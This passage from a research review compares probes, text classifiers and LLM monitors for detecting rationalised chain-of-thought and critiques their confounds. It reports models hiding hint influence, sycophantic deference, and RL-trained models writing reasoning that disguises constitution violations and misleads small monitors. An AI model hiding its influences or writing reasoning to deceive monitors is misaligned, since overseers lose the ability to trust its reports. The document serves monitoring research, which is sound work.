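Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes on the vector from just before the first token of reasoning. These probes separated motivated from aligned responses about as well as the monitor, which had the full trace. On the harder task of separating motivated responses from all others, including resistant ones, the probes' AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.82.

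Such a probe could warn a developer before the model writes a rationalisation. It would only be predicting the rationalisation, however, because the model has not yet written any reasoning. It might work by detecting that the model has low confidence in its answer and is therefore easily swayed.

A third set of probes predicted which option the hint pointed to, a task Mirtaheri and Belkin call hint recovery. For Qwen on MMLU with a sycophancy hint, accuracy at layer 20 was 0.99 at the beginning of the reasoning, fell to near the chance level of 0.25 in the middle, and rose to 0.95 at the end. They suggest that the model re-engages with the hinted choice as it approaches its answer, and they attribute the smaller margin for Llama to weaker hint recovery at the end of its reasoning.

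A simpler possible explanation for the end of this curve is that the probe picks up the answer the model is about to give, which is also the hinted option in motivated and aligned responses. The hint and the answer differ in resistant responses, so measuring hint recovery on those alone would separate the two explanations. The model could still have access to the hint during the dip in the middle. A token's vector may carry only what the model needs at that moment, while later tokens can still draw on the hint in the prompt through the model's attention mechanism.

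### A trained probe and an untrained monitor

Mirtaheri and Belkin's probe and monitor differ in training as well as input. The probe uses activations and was trained on thousands of labelled responses from the same model, dataset and hint type it was tested on. The monitor, GPT-5-nano, is a small model that uses the text and was given only a general instruction, with no labelled examples. Mirtaheri and Belkin report no text classifier trained on the same labels, so it is unclear from their results how much of the probe's advantage comes from the activations.

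The keyword filter also affects the comparison, because it removes traces in which the text reveals the hint's influence. This makes sense for studying rationalisation that hides its source, but it means the results apply to traces selected for lacking the most obvious textual evidence. A monitor would do better on unfiltered traces.

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* supplies the missing control on a small scale. It compares an untrained monitor (Qwen3-14B), a language model fine-tuned to classify the text, and a probe on the answer tokens. The fine-tuned classifier and the probe learned from the same labels, with motivated responses as the positives.

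On mathematics problems, monitors that read the reasoning could match the probe, because the text often showed the reasoning leading to one number and the model giving another as its answer. On commonsense questions, the text was less useful because several lines of reasoning can support the same answer. The probe performed well most consistently across the two tasks.

These experiments used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that the researchers had fine-tuned to exploit hints. The version that writes out its reasoning answered 98.6% of the mathematics problems correctly with a hint and 59.5% without one. Its traces were short chains of equations, and a larger model writing several paragraphs might make its calculation agree with the hint more consistently. Still, the better detection method varied by task, so the result counts against any general claim that probing activations works better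 than reading the text.

Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, compared probes with trained text classifiers on larger models. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B mathematics problems, and when a model answered wrongly, they asked again with a hint towards the correct answer. They kept the trace if the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint. For comparison, they used problems the model had solved without a hint. They removed the hint and ran each question and trace through the model again to obtain activations, so that the probe could not read the hint directly.

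| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B, AUC | Qwen-2.5-7B, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on question and trace | 0.752 | 0.835 |
| Trained text classifier | 0.611 | 0.751 |
| Surface features of the text | 0.626 | 0.703 |
| Probe on question alone | 0.646 | 0.664 |

The probe beat the best alternative by 0.106 for Llama and 0.084 for Qwen. This comparison is better evidence than one with an untrained monitor, but the text classifier was weak. It applied logistic regression to representations from RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, and Angdembay and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger text model could narrow the gap.

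### What besides rationalisation could predict the label

A response that follows the hint is aligned if the model would have chosen the hinted option without the hint, and motivated if it would have chosen a different one. Anything that helps predict the model's choice without the hint therefore helps predict the label, and the correct answer is an obvious candidate.

For example, suppose a model gets 80% of four-option questions right without a hint, hints point to each option equally often, and the model is equally likely to switch to any option it didn't originally choose. The hint is then correct in 80% of aligned cases but in only about 7% of motivated ones. A detector that flagged a response as motivated whenever the hint was wrong would have an AUC of 0.87 without using the reasoning.

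A trained probe can learn such a rule from its examples. GPT-5-nano could probably solve many of the questions too, but nothing in its instructions suggests treating a wrong hint as evidence. Mirtaheri and Belkin could check how much this matters for their probes by reporting results separately for correct and wrong hints. They could also train a classifier on the question and the hinted option, without the trace, to measure how well the prompt alone predicts the label.

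Angdembay and colleagues remove correctness as a clue, since all their traces end in the right answer. Question difficulty remains a clue, because one group consists of problems the model first got wrong and the other of problems it solved. Their probe scored 0.646 and 0.664 on the question alone, so some of the difference between the groups was already present in the questions. Matching the groups on how often the model solves each problem would be a better control.

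The labels are also fragile because each depends on a single pair of runs. Greedy decoding hides this problem, since repeating a prompt gives the same answer even when the decision was close. Replacing the hint with a neutral sentence of similar length would show how often an irrelevant change also switches the answer. Repeated runs with random sampling, like those of Ivanova and colleagues, would give a rate instead of a single label.

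Angdembay and colleagues used random sampling. When they reran Llama without a hint on the problems labelled as hint-induced switches, it solved 59% of them, so it isn't safe to assume that the model needed the hint to answer these problems correctly. For a stricter set, they kept only problems that the model failed on two further attempts, which left 47 of 185 for Llama and 20 of 70 for Qwen. The probes scored 0.818 and 0.837 in cross-validation on this set, so noisy labels do not account for the signal. The improvement for Llama could come from cleaner labels or from the harder problems that the stricter rule selects.

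Anyone who knows what the hint is can delete it and run the question again, which gives the label without a probe or monitor. A detector is more useful when nobody knows what influenced the model. Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes were each trained for one known type of hint, and their monitor received a description of it, so neither result shows how well detection would work in that situation.

### An informal replication with larger scores

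*Reasoning Model Activations May Encode Hint Influence That Chain-of-Thought Doesn't Reveal*, an informal 2026 follow-up, trained linear probes on two OLMo models using traces and labels from Young. For the 32-billion-parameter model on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the probe's AUC was 0.849 before the reasoning and 0.945 after it. These scores are higher than most above, but the task was easier in two ways.

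First, all the hints point to wrong answers, and the label records whether the hint changed the model's answer, so a response that wasn't influenced usually ends in a different option from the hinted one. A probe at the end of the reasoning can score well by detecting whether the model is about to give the hinted answer, which is much easier than separating motivated from aligned responses. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* uses correct hints to avoid this problem.

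Second, the six types of hint differ greatly in how often they work. In the test data, the hint changed the answer in 11.4% of cases when it was a visual pattern and in 81.8% when it claimed unauthorised access to the answer key. Ranking the 264 test cases only by the success rate of their hint type gives an AUC of about 0.75. A probe can learn the type of hint from the prompt, so part of its score of 0.849 before reasoning may come from recognising the hint type. When the follow-up trained and tested probes on one hint type at a time, their average AUC after reasoning was 0.845 instead of 0.945, although these probes also had fewer training examples.

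The comparison with text separates traces that disclose the hint from traces that don't. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, detected influence in only about 25% of the influenced traces that didn't acknowledge the hint, while the probe detected about 88%. Both correctly classified about 63% of uninfluenced traces. Multiplying these two rates gives a g-mean² of 0.55 for the probe and 0.16 for Haiku. Qwen 3.6 Plus flagged nearly all the influenced traces but also about three quarters of the others, for a g-mean² of about 0.25, the same as random guessing.

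Neither text detector was trained on the labels, so the follow-up has the same weakness as the original comparison. The disclosure labels are also uncertain. They come from keyword patterns and LLM judges, and Young cut the reasoning to 4,000 characters before giving it to the judges, so they could have missed an acknowledgment in a long trace.

The follow-up describes its write-up as "extremely rushed", and some of its numbers conflict. It reports 174 influenced cases in a test set that, according to its table, contains 129. It also says that question difficulty might explain the score before reasoning. It plans a good control for this, which is to train a probe on activations from the unhinted prompt and check whether that probe predicts the response to the hint equally well.

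One of its smaller experiments tested probes before and after the reasoning, at the same layer. The probe trained before the reasoning scored 0.749 at that point but only 0.563 after the reasoning. The probe trained after the reasoning scored 0.938 at that point but only 0.557 before the reasoning. The two probes seem to use different information. The earlier one may measure susceptibility to the hint, and the later one whether the model ended up following it.

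*Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) tested deference to a user's wrong suggestion and found weaker signals before reasoning. Probes at the end of the prompt had an accuracy of 55–68%, which rose by 8 to 18 percentage points as the model reasoned. The paper describes the early figures as near chance and concludes that sycophancy builds up during reasoning. These figures do not necessarily conflict with Mirtaheri and Belkin's AUCs of 0.65 to 0.82, because accuracy and AUC are different scales. If the scores in each class follow bell curves of equal width and the classes are equally large, those AUCs correspond to accuracies of about 61–74%, which overlap with the 55–68% range. Both sets of results fit a weak signal before the reasoning and a stronger one after it.

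### From hints to rationalisation that people identified

Angdembay and colleagues tested whether a detector trained on hints also recognises rationalisation in ordinary traces, using traces from FaithCoT-Bench that people had annotated as faithful or unfaithful. They trained probes on their hint-induced switches and, separately, on traces in which they had given the model the correct answer and told it to write convincing reasoning for it.

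The probes trained on instructed justifications did not transfer to annotated traces. On data of the same kind as their training data, they beat chance in all seven models tested, with an AUC of 0.809 for Qwen-2.5-7B. On annotated traces with wrong answers, the average AUC over Llama's layers was 0.431. On annotated traces with correct answers, neither model's result was clearly above chance. This supports the suspicion that giving a model an answer and asking it for a justification produces patterns specific to that procedure.

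Probes trained on hints did somewhat better. For Llama, they averaged 0.616 on the annotated traces with wrong answers. A probe trained on the questions alone averaged 0.413 on the same traces, so question difficulty is unlikely to explain the transfer. The result is odd because every hint-induced trace ended in a correct answer. On annotated traces with correct answers, where the unfaithful ones are labelled as post-hoc reasoning, the average was only 0.555, which could be chance.

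Transfer also depended on the model and the training questions. Qwen's probes averaged 0.484 on the wrong-answer traces when trained on mathematics, but 0.553 when trained on LogiQA, a set of logic questions. Llama showed the reverse pattern, with no transfer from LogiQA. The Qwen effect is small and comes from an exploratory analysis that did not correct for the number of comparisons.

Angdembay and colleagues also compared a Llama probe with a GPT-4o-mini judge on 144 annotated traces with wrong answers. They trained this probe directly on the annotations. The two detectors' scores had a correlation of only 0.05, and combining them gave a modest but statistically significant improvement over the judge alone. At least for this model and judge, the activations contained information that the judge had not extracted from the text, though a text classifier trained on the annotations might have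 extracted some of it.

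## Word statistics, LLM monitors and probes compared on the same reasoning traces

The 2026 testbed of Ivanova and colleagues includes a text classifier trained on the same labels as the probe, which Mirtaheri and Belkin's comparison lacked. Two of its nine tasks concern rationalisation in Qwen3-32B. In one, the user states an opinion before asking for the model's judgement. In the other, the prompt reports the opinion of a "Stanford professor". Each detector gets a single reasoning trace that the model wrote in response to such a prompt, and has to determine whether the opinion produced the answer.

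### Fifty runs with the influence and fifty without

The first task uses stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Ivanova and colleagues kept only stories with more than 50 votes and over 80% agreement. In the control condition, Qwen3-32B answers A if the author was in the wrong and B if not. In the other condition, the user first writes "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think", or expresses the opposite opinion.

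In one story, a man told his friends that he wouldn't want his wife to meet a single man alone. Without an opinion from the user, Qwen cited the wife's agreement with the rule as a sign of mutual consent and answered B. When the user thought the man was in the wrong, Qwen mentioned her agreement again, but gave more weight to the friends' disapproval and answered A. The second trace never mentions the user's opinion. It includes the remark "I'm a bit torn", but a model could write that about any difficult case.

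One pair of runs can't establish that the opinion caused the switch, because Qwen's answers vary from run to run. Suppose a model answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and an opinion favouring B has no effect on it. In 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of pairs, the model will answer A without the opinion and B with it. A researcher who relied on single pairs would label all of these as motivated.

Ivanova and colleagues therefore rely on the switch rate, which is how much more often the model gives the suggested answer in 50 runs with the suggestion than in 50 runs without it. For the indifferent model above, the true switch rate is zero, and the measured rate has a standard error of √(2 × 0.24/50), or about 10 percentage points. The measured rate would exceed the 30-point threshold for a sycophantic label on only about one question in a thousand. Such a question would also fail the separate requirement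 that the model give the suggested answer in less than 15% of runs without the suggestion.

The estimates are fairly rough even for questions that qualify. If agreement rises from 10% to 45%, the measured switch rate is 35 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 16 points.

In some of the traces labelled sycophantic, the model would have agreed with the user anyway, so a detector that identified every cause correctly would appear to miss these traces. Ivanova and colleagues follow Guan and colleagues' *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) in adjusting the true-positive rate to allow for effects that also appear without the influence. After this adjustment, the usual chance level of 0.25 for g-mean² may be only approximate.

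A trace counts as non-sycophantic if the question's switch rate is below 5 points and the answer matches the majority answer from the control runs. Traces from questions with switch rates between 5 and 30 points are excluded. This makes the labels cleaner but the test easier than ordinary use, where a detector would also have to classify the doubtful cases.

As written, the rule also admits traces in which Qwen rejects the user's opinion, the resistant cases that Mirtaheri and Belkin excluded from their main test. Sycophantic traces always agree with the user, so a detector could improve its score just by checking whether the model agreed. Scoring the traces that agree with the user separately would show how much this matters.

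### The competing detectors

Three of the detectors are a linear probe, an attention probe and a probe that uses a sparse autoencoder, which is a network trained to reconstruct each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. For each feature, this third probe keeps the highest value in the trace, so a feature with the values 0, 0.2, 3.1 and 0 on four tokens gets 3.1. It then selects the features that correlate best with the label and fits a logistic regression to them.

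The trained text detector is a TF-IDF classifier, which also uses logistic regression. The remaining four are versions of a GPT-5.2 monitor. Two get only a description of the task (zero-shot), and two also get a few labelled examples (few-shot). In each pair, one answers yes or no and the other gives a score from 0 to 100.

For each probe, Ivanova and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings and 99 thresholds, and kept whichever gave the highest g-mean² on a validation set. They used the same threshold in all further tests, including those on unfamiliar questions. For the user-preference task, the validation set had 1,408 traces from only 42 stories. Traces about the same story have much in common, so they provide less evidence for choosing a threshold than 1,408 independent traces would.

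No story or question appears in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. For the out-of-distribution tests, the user-preference task uses Reddit comments that Qwen has to classify as sarcastic or sincere, again with and without the user's view. The professor task uses PIQA, a set of practical questions, such as how to remove permanent marker from wood, each with two candidate solutions.

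The results below are g-mean² scores, with a dash where the write-up states no exact figure:

| Detector | User preference, moral stories | User preference, sarcasm | Professor, familiar questions | Professor, PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.809 | about chance | 0.66 | moderate fall |
| Attention probe | – | about chance | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Sparse-autoencoder probe | – | about chance | 0.63 | moderate fall |
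| TF-IDF | – | smallest fall | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.2, zero-shot | – | about chance | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.2, few-shot | 0.825 | about chance | 0.77 | – |

On familiar questions, activations gave no advantage over text. In the user-preference task, an LLM monitor given a handful of examples did about as well as a linear probe trained on 6,456 traces; their scores differed by 0.016, which is negligible for a test set of 55 stories. In the professor task, both kinds of monitor beat every probe, and the best probe scored only 0.01 higher than a classifier that counts words.

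PIQA gives the strongest result for activations. The attention probe scored 0.27 more than TF-IDF and 0.21 more than the zero-shot monitor. But Ivanova and colleagues took the test set's 1,196 traces from only 20 questions, so the result could be fragile. If there were ten questions of each kind and a detector judged all traces of a question alike, getting eight of each kind right would give a g-mean² of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Misjudging one more question would lower it to 0.56. The attention probe was also the best of three probes on this test but the worst on familiar questions. Its rise from 0.60 to 0.67 probably reflects easier questions or luck, since nothing in its training prepared it for PIQA.

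TF-IDF fell least on sarcasm, but this means little without its score, because a detector that starts low can't fall far. On another task in the testbed, about whether an answer is typical of the model, TF-IDF kept 98% of its score on unfamiliar questions, but that score was at chance both before and after the drop (0.246 and 0.241). Ivanova and colleagues take the sarcasm result to suggest that some textual markers of sycophancy carry over between subjects. The professor task doesn't support a general rule of this kind, since TF-IDF had one of the largest falls there.

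### Lost signal or a misplaced threshold

G-mean² can fall on new questions because the signal is lost, or only because the threshold was suited to the old questions. Comparing g-mean² with AUC helps distinguish these two causes.

Without the adjustment described above, g-mean² is the probability that the threshold flags a randomly chosen rationalised trace and passes a randomly chosen non-rationalised one. The rationalised trace has the higher score in every such pair, so these pairs also count towards the AUC. The AUC also counts correctly ordered pairs in which both traces fall on the same side of the threshold, so it is never lower than g-mean². A large gap between the two means that the detector correctly ranks many pairs that its threshold does not separate.

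For example, suppose a detector's scores follow two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for ordinary traces and 2 for rationalised ones. With the threshold at 1, it classifies 84% of each kind correctly, giving a g-mean² of 0.71 and an AUC of 0.92. If all scores fall by 2 on a new subject, perhaps because the traces are shorter or use different words, the detector still passes nearly all ordinary traces at the same threshold but catches only 16% of the rationalised ones. Its g-mean² drops to 0.16, below the 0.25 expected from a coin toss, while its AUC stays at 0.92.

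Something like this seems to have happened with sarcasm. The AUC scores held up better than the g-mean² scores, and Ivanova and colleagues attribute much of the fall to thresholds chosen on the moral stories. This explanation doesn't cover the yes-or-no monitors, which have no numerical threshold to carry over. For the few-shot version, the examples given to GPT-5.2 might have a similar effect, because they came from moral stories and may not resemble sycophantic traces about sarcasm.

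A developer could often correct a poorly placed threshold with a small labelled sample from the new subject. Without labels, a developer who expects about a third of the traces to be rationalised could flag the highest-scoring third. Neither method would help a detector whose AUC had fallen to 0.5.

The professor task shows roughly the reverse pattern. Ivanova and colleagues observe that g-mean² was higher there than in the user-preference task but AUC was considerably lower. This must refer mainly to the unfamiliar questions, because the best g-mean² scores on familiar ones were higher for user preference. If so, the thresholds transferred better to PIQA than to sarcasm, although the rankings were worse. Detectors therefore appear to generalise better from one professor hint to another than from one user opinion to another if judged only by g-mean², but worse if judged only by AUC.

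The comparison between text and activations can also depend on the measure. In another task in the testbed, Gemma 3 27B has a command for shutting itself down, and the user repeatedly rejects its answers. Detectors have to predict whether Gemma will use the command in its next response. The linear and sparse-autoencoder probes substantially outperformed every text-based method by g-mean², but the probes and the scoring monitors were similar by AUC. The probes' apparent advantage therefore came from better thresholds, not from information that only activations contain.

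On sarcasm, a baseline using only the model's uncertainty about its answer reached an AUC of 0.83, which is competitive with the best methods, so a good AUC there doesn't prove that a detector recognises deference.

### Two descriptions of the professor task

The write-up describes the familiar questions of the professor task in two incompatible ways. In the first, they are exam questions. One passage mentions 740 of them, drawn from MMLU and from harder sets of science and medical questions, while another lists four sources that add up to 450. In the second, they are 603 moral dilemmas from a collection called Daily Dilemmas, split across training, validation and test sets. The labelling rules differ too. For exam questions, a trace counts as following the hint if the question's switch rate is above 25 points, and as independent if it is at most 2. For moral dilemmas, the thresholds are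 30 and 10. It is unclear from the write-up alone which version produced the scores.

The hint is supposed to always point to the correct answer, but most moral dilemmas have no correct answer, which affects what the scores mean.

The exam version would also confound deference with subject matter. On average, the professor's opinion raised agreement by 58 points on the medical questions and 41 points on the graduate-level science questions, but by only 2 points on general MMLU questions and zero on school science. Most traces that followed the hint would be about medicine or advanced science, while many of the independent ones would be about easier subjects. A word-count classifier could score well by recognising words such as "patient" and "diagnosis". It might never have learned any textual signs of deference, so its fall from 0.65 to 0.40 on PIQA, which contains little medicine, would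 not show that those signs fail to transfer.

Ivanova and colleagues assume that the training data were moral dilemmas, and conclude from the fall that markers of deference in moral reasoning don't carry over to practical reasoning. That is plausible if the assumption is correct.

In both versions and in the user-preference task, the two kinds of trace come from different questions. The model is easier to sway on some questions, so a detector can do better than chance by learning what those questions have in common. Angdembay and colleagues' control, a probe trained on the question alone, would measure this effect directly.

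Probes may have an unfair advantage over the TF-IDF classifier, which is given only the words of the reasoning. The activations at those words come from a model that has processed the whole prompt, so they can carry information about the question and the suggested answer that the trace never repeats. Ivanova and colleagues recognise a similar problem in tasks that hide the beginning of a trace, where the later activations can reveal the hidden text to a probe but not to a monitor. Some of the attention probe's lead on PIQA could therefore come from information about the prompt. Giving the text classifier the prompt as well would make the comparison fairer.

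### How fair the contest is to monitors

On average across the testbed's seven main tasks, all the trained methods scored higher than the monitors on unfamiliar data, and TF-IDF and the attention probe were clearly above chance. No method was best on every task, and an average over seven tasks is weak evidence. Ivanova and colleagues decline to call probes or TF-IDF better than language models for monitoring, because the trained methods had thousands of labelled traces while the monitors had at most a few.

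The researchers also chose tasks on which monitors do badly. According to the abstract of *When “Just Read the Chain of Thought” Fails*, an earlier version of the paper with five tasks, current language models do so well on existing monitoring benchmarks that these can no longer distinguish better methods from worse ones. The researchers built the testbed to fill that gap, and they changed the professor task when monitors did well on an early variant. This is a sensible way to find out where new methods are needed, but the results can't be used to estimate how often reading the text fails in general. Most of the tasks are also unlike real deployments, because monitors usually do well on realistic tasks.

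A better prompt or a stronger model might raise the monitors' scores. The later conference version, *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, uses optimised prompts, but its monitors still frequently did no better than chance.

But a monitor can fail even when the evidence is in the text. When the task was to predict whether Qwen was about to stop reasoning, the monitors scored below chance on unfamiliar data, while TF-IDF, which had access only to words, did far better. The text therefore contained information that GPT-5.2 didn't use. For rationalisation, likewise, the right test of what activations add is a comparison with the strongest text classifier that can be trained on the same labels. TF-IDF is a weak one, and a fine-tuned language model might close some of the gap on PIQA.

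### When the reasoning makes a monitor's judgement worse

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, studied an influence that a model had acquired in training. Unlike a user's opinion or a professor's hint, this influence isn't in the prompt, where somebody could find and remove it. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for preferred outputs. In one setting, they rewarded it for recommending a smaller immediate benefit over a larger delayed one, or the reverse. In another, they rewarded it for recommending a safe option over a risky one, or the reverse. In a third, they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests.

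They then tested each model with a constitution, a list of principles in the prompt that called for the opposite of what training had rewarded. As training progressed, the models followed the constitution less and increasingly wrote reasoning that made their choices look compliant. In one case, the constitution called for the greatest long-term benefit, but the model recommended the immediate option, arguing that the person might not need the delayed one in a year. This happened both when models trained towards safe choices were given a constitution that called for risk and when the two were reversed.

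Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning, in the psychological sense of reasoning towards a desired conclusion by stressing what supports it and playing down what doesn't. They distinguish it from unfaithfulness because a trace may accurately record how the model reasoned even if that reasoning was biased towards a conclusion that training had fixed. A test of whether the trace matches the model's internal process could therefore miss the bias.

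Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rated how motivated the reasoning in each trace was, from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of the researchers rated 50 traces on the same scale. The two ratings matched exactly in 27 cases and were within one point in 46. With the scale reduced to two categories, agreement was κ = 0.80. This shows that a capable model can reproduce a human reader's judgement, but all 50 traces came from one setting at one stage of training, and the reader may have been wrong about some of them. The finding that the models increasingly violated the constitution is more secure because, for the choices between two options, it depends only on which option the model recommended.

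The next experiment tested a monitor that judged whether a response followed the constitution. The monitor was the original Llama 3 8B Instruct, since developers commonly use small, cheap models for this work. It judged each response twice, once with only the constitution and the final answer, and once with the reasoning as well. Howe and Carroll counted the cases in which the monitor correctly identified a violation from the answer alone but approved the same answer after reading the reasoning. The number of these cases rose over training in all five settings.

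The number of cases in which the reasoning misled the monitor could rise even if the reasoning became no more persuasive, because the models also committed more violations as training went on. If the reasoning misled the monitor about one violation in five, there would be 2 such cases when a model committed 10 violations and 10 when it committed 50. The share of violations about which the monitor was misled would distinguish more persuasive reasoning from more frequent violations.

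The count also leaves out any violations that the monitor caught only when it saw the reasoning, so the net effect could be smaller. A small model may change some verdicts just because it has more text to read, regardless of content, and a control with neutral text of the same length would show how many. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment once, on test sets of about 60 examples, and report no error bars.

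The models' instructions also made rationalisation more likely. Outside the harmful-request setting, they told the model to state what it believed was the correct response before working through the principles. When the researchers instead told the models simply to follow the constitution, compliance was higher on average. Motivated reasoning still usually increased over training, but less smoothly.

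With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the monitor, the upward trend disappeared. The reasoning misled it in at most 2 of about 60 cases, no matter how long the model had trained. The problem may therefore depend on how capable the monitor is compared with the model it checks. The better monitor was checking a much weaker model, so this result doesn't show how well a monitor would perform on a model as capable as itself.

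Developers could try to save money by having a small monitor pass suspicious cases on to a larger one. Howe and Carroll point out that this fails when the small monitor accepts the reasoning, because it then doesn't pass the case on. But in every case they counted, the small monitor's two verdicts disagreed. A system that collected both verdicts and passed on each disagreement would catch all of these cases, though it would have to run the small monitor twice.

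This safeguard works only if a monitor can detect the problem from the answer alone. In the choice settings, the constitution calls for one option and the model recommends the other, so a monitor can identify the violation without seeing the model's reasoning. In the professor task, the answer is the same whether the model deferred or worked it out, so a monitor has to rely on the trace.

Larger and newer monitors can also do worse when they see a model's reasoning. In a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute, reported by Exame (2026), adding the full reasoning to the record of a model's actions raised the share of violations that a monitor missed from 19% to 51%, although OpenAI's system card doesn't give the number of cases or a cause. Exame also mentions conference results from other researchers who found the opposite effect, with the reasoning helping monitors catch problems that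 they missed when they saw only the actions.

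## Surface features that give the label away

A detector can score well just by picking up differences in length, subject or formatting between the rationalised traces in a dataset and the others. Researchers can control for most of these differences, but some controls also remove real evidence of rationalisation.

### Length

Suppose that the rationalised traces in a dataset average 260 words and the others 310, and that the lengths in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 60. A detector that only counts words, and treats shorter traces as more suspicious, orders a pair correctly whenever the rationalised trace is the shorter one. The difference in length within a random pair averages 50 words, with a standard deviation of √(60² + 60²) ≈ 85, so

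AUC = Φ(50/√(60² + 60²)) ≈ 0.72

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z.

Keeping equal numbers of rationalised and other traces in each narrow band of length controls for length and brings the AUC of length alone back to about 0.5. The two curves in this example overlap by about 68%, so matching 1,000 traces of each kind would keep about 680 of each and discard the rest.

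The bands have to be narrow compared with the spread of lengths. When predicting when Qwen would stop reasoning, Ivanova and colleagues balanced the two classes within bands of 500 tokens. This suits traces that run to thousands of tokens, but most of the traces in the example above would fall into a single band, so length would still help predict the label. For another task, they paired traces whose lengths differed by about 2.5% on average. They describe no length matching for the two tasks about deference to a user or a professor, so length may have contributed to those scores.

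Length is also an unstable cue. If the rationalised traces in a new dataset were 50 words longer than the others instead of shorter, the detector above would score 0.28, far below chance. Published results don't establish whether rationalised traces tend to be longer or shorter. Anthropic found that traces that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than traces that mentioned it. Young found no consistent relation between length and faithfulness across 12 models. GPT-OSS-120B and Seed-1.6-Flash wrote traces of similar median length (951 and 993 tokens), but GPT-OSS acknowledged the hint in 84.9% of cases and Seed in 39.7%.

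These findings are compatible, because Young compared different models, and unfaithful traces could still be longer within each model. Both studies measured whether a trace acknowledged the hint, but neither compared the length of rationalised traces with that of traces in which the model reached the same answer independently.

### Correctness

In an early version of the professor task, Ivanova and colleagues allowed hints that pointed to wrong answers. Monitors achieved an AUC above 0.96 because they could often identify the label just by checking whether the model's answer was correct.

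The arithmetic is simple. For a detector that only answers yes or no,

AUC = (1 + true-positive rate − false-positive rate) / 2

Suppose traces that follow a hint always end in a wrong answer, while independent traces end in the right one 95% of the time. A monitor that can solve the questions and flags every wrong answer has a true-positive rate of 1, a false-positive rate of 0.05 and an AUC of 0.975. It uses only the final answer, so removing the reasoning from the traces would not change its score.

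Ivanova and colleagues solved this by making every hint correct, but their test therefore leaves out the cases that matter most for safety, in which a model argues for something false. Mirtaheri and Belkin note that models may process correct and misleading hints differently, so a detector that works on correct hints might fail on misleading ones. Another solution would be to compare traces that follow a wrong hint with traces in which the model made the same mistake without a hint. Researchers would need many more questions to collect enough of these unaided mistakes.

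Questions without a right answer can have a similar problem. The moral stories in the user-preference task all had over 80% agreement among Reddit voters. A trace counts as sycophantic only if the model rarely gives the suggested verdict on its own. If the model usually gives the majority verdict, sycophantic traces will mostly end in the unpopular one, and a monitor could do well by flagging verdicts that differ from its own. This might partly explain why monitors did well on the moral stories and poorly on sarcasm, where people often disagree.

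Ivanova and colleagues ran a suitable check for a different task, recognising answers that are untypical of Qwen. They asked their monitor model, GPT-5.2, to answer each dilemma 50 times and found that its answers did not closely match Qwen's usual ones. The same check on the moral stories would show how well a monitor could do by relying only on its own opinion.

### Uncertainty

Entropy measures how evenly a probability distribution is spread over the possible answers. If pᵢ is the probability of answer i, the entropy is

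H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

With two options, it is 0.69 when they are equally likely, 0.33 at 90% to 10%, and 0.06 at 99% to 1%. Ivanova and colleagues computed it from the answers they forced after each sentence. In the user-preference task, sycophantic traces generally had higher entropy, although the two groups overlapped. This entropy was the uncertainty measure that rivalled the best detectors, with an AUC of 0.83. (The write-up's main text assigns this figure to the sarcasm questions, while a figure caption gives it without naming the questions.)

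Ivanova and colleagues treat uncertainty as a confounder because the model may have been unsure, and the suggestion may have decided its answer without any distinctly sycophantic reasoning. A detector of indecision would also flag an undecided model that weighed the case fairly and happened to side with the user. If the detector flags undecided traces from the control condition, where there is no opinion to defer to, it is detecting indecision.

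But uncertainty also makes a model more likely to yield, since a model that is confident in B is harder to move to A. The user's opinion may even create some of the uncertainty by conflicting with the evidence in the story. If so, the entropy of the trace is partly an effect of the influence that the detector is meant to find, and matching traces on entropy would hide that effect.

A better control is to match questions on the model's entropy when the prompt contains no opinion. The opinion can't have affected those runs, so their entropy reflects only how undecided the model was without it. If sycophantic traces still have higher entropy after matching, the remaining difference is more likely to come from the opinion.

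The high entropy also suggests that some of the traces labelled sycophantic may not be rationalisations in the strict sense. If the user's opinion had fixed the verdict before the reasoning began, the forced answers should favour that verdict from the first sentence, and entropy should be low. High entropy fits better with a model that remained undecided and gave the opinion some weight.

### Question identity

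Researchers often generate dozens of traces for each question. Suppose one question is about slicing a bagel and all its traces are labelled rationalised. If some of these traces are in the training set and others are in the test set, a word-count classifier can label the test traces correctly by learning the word "bagel". Ivanova and colleagues prevent this by splitting the data by question, as do Mirtaheri and Belkin, who also keep all the hinted versions of a question on the same side of the split.

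A detector can still learn which kinds of question make the model easy to sway. Mirtaheri and Belkin hint at each option in turn, so a four-option question produces four hinted prompts. Suppose the model never changes its answer on half the questions and follows every hint on the other half. Each question in the first half then gives one aligned response and three resistant ones, and the main test leaves out the resistant ones. Each question in the second half gives one aligned response and three motivated ones.

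A detector that detects only whether a question is pliable would give every motivated response a high score. Half the aligned responses would get a low score and the other half would tie with the motivated ones, so the AUC would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Comparing motivated and aligned responses only within the same question would reduce the AUC to 0.5. Mirtaheri and Belkin's design allows this comparison because each pliable question provides both kinds of response.

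Ivanova and colleagues balanced the two classes within each prompt for some tasks, including the one about when Qwen would stop reasoning. They couldn't do this for the user-preference and professor tasks, because their labels depend on how much the suggestion changes the answers to the whole question.

Another option is to compare traces that reach the same answer to the same question with and without the hint. If the model answers B in 10% of runs without the hint and 90% with it, only about one in nine of the hinted B traces would have ended in B anyway, so the labels would be fairly accurate. However, 50 runs without the hint would produce only about five B traces for comparison. A probe would also need activations computed without the hint in the prompt, as in Angdembay and colleagues' experiment, because otherwise it could just detect the hint.

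### Mentions of the hint

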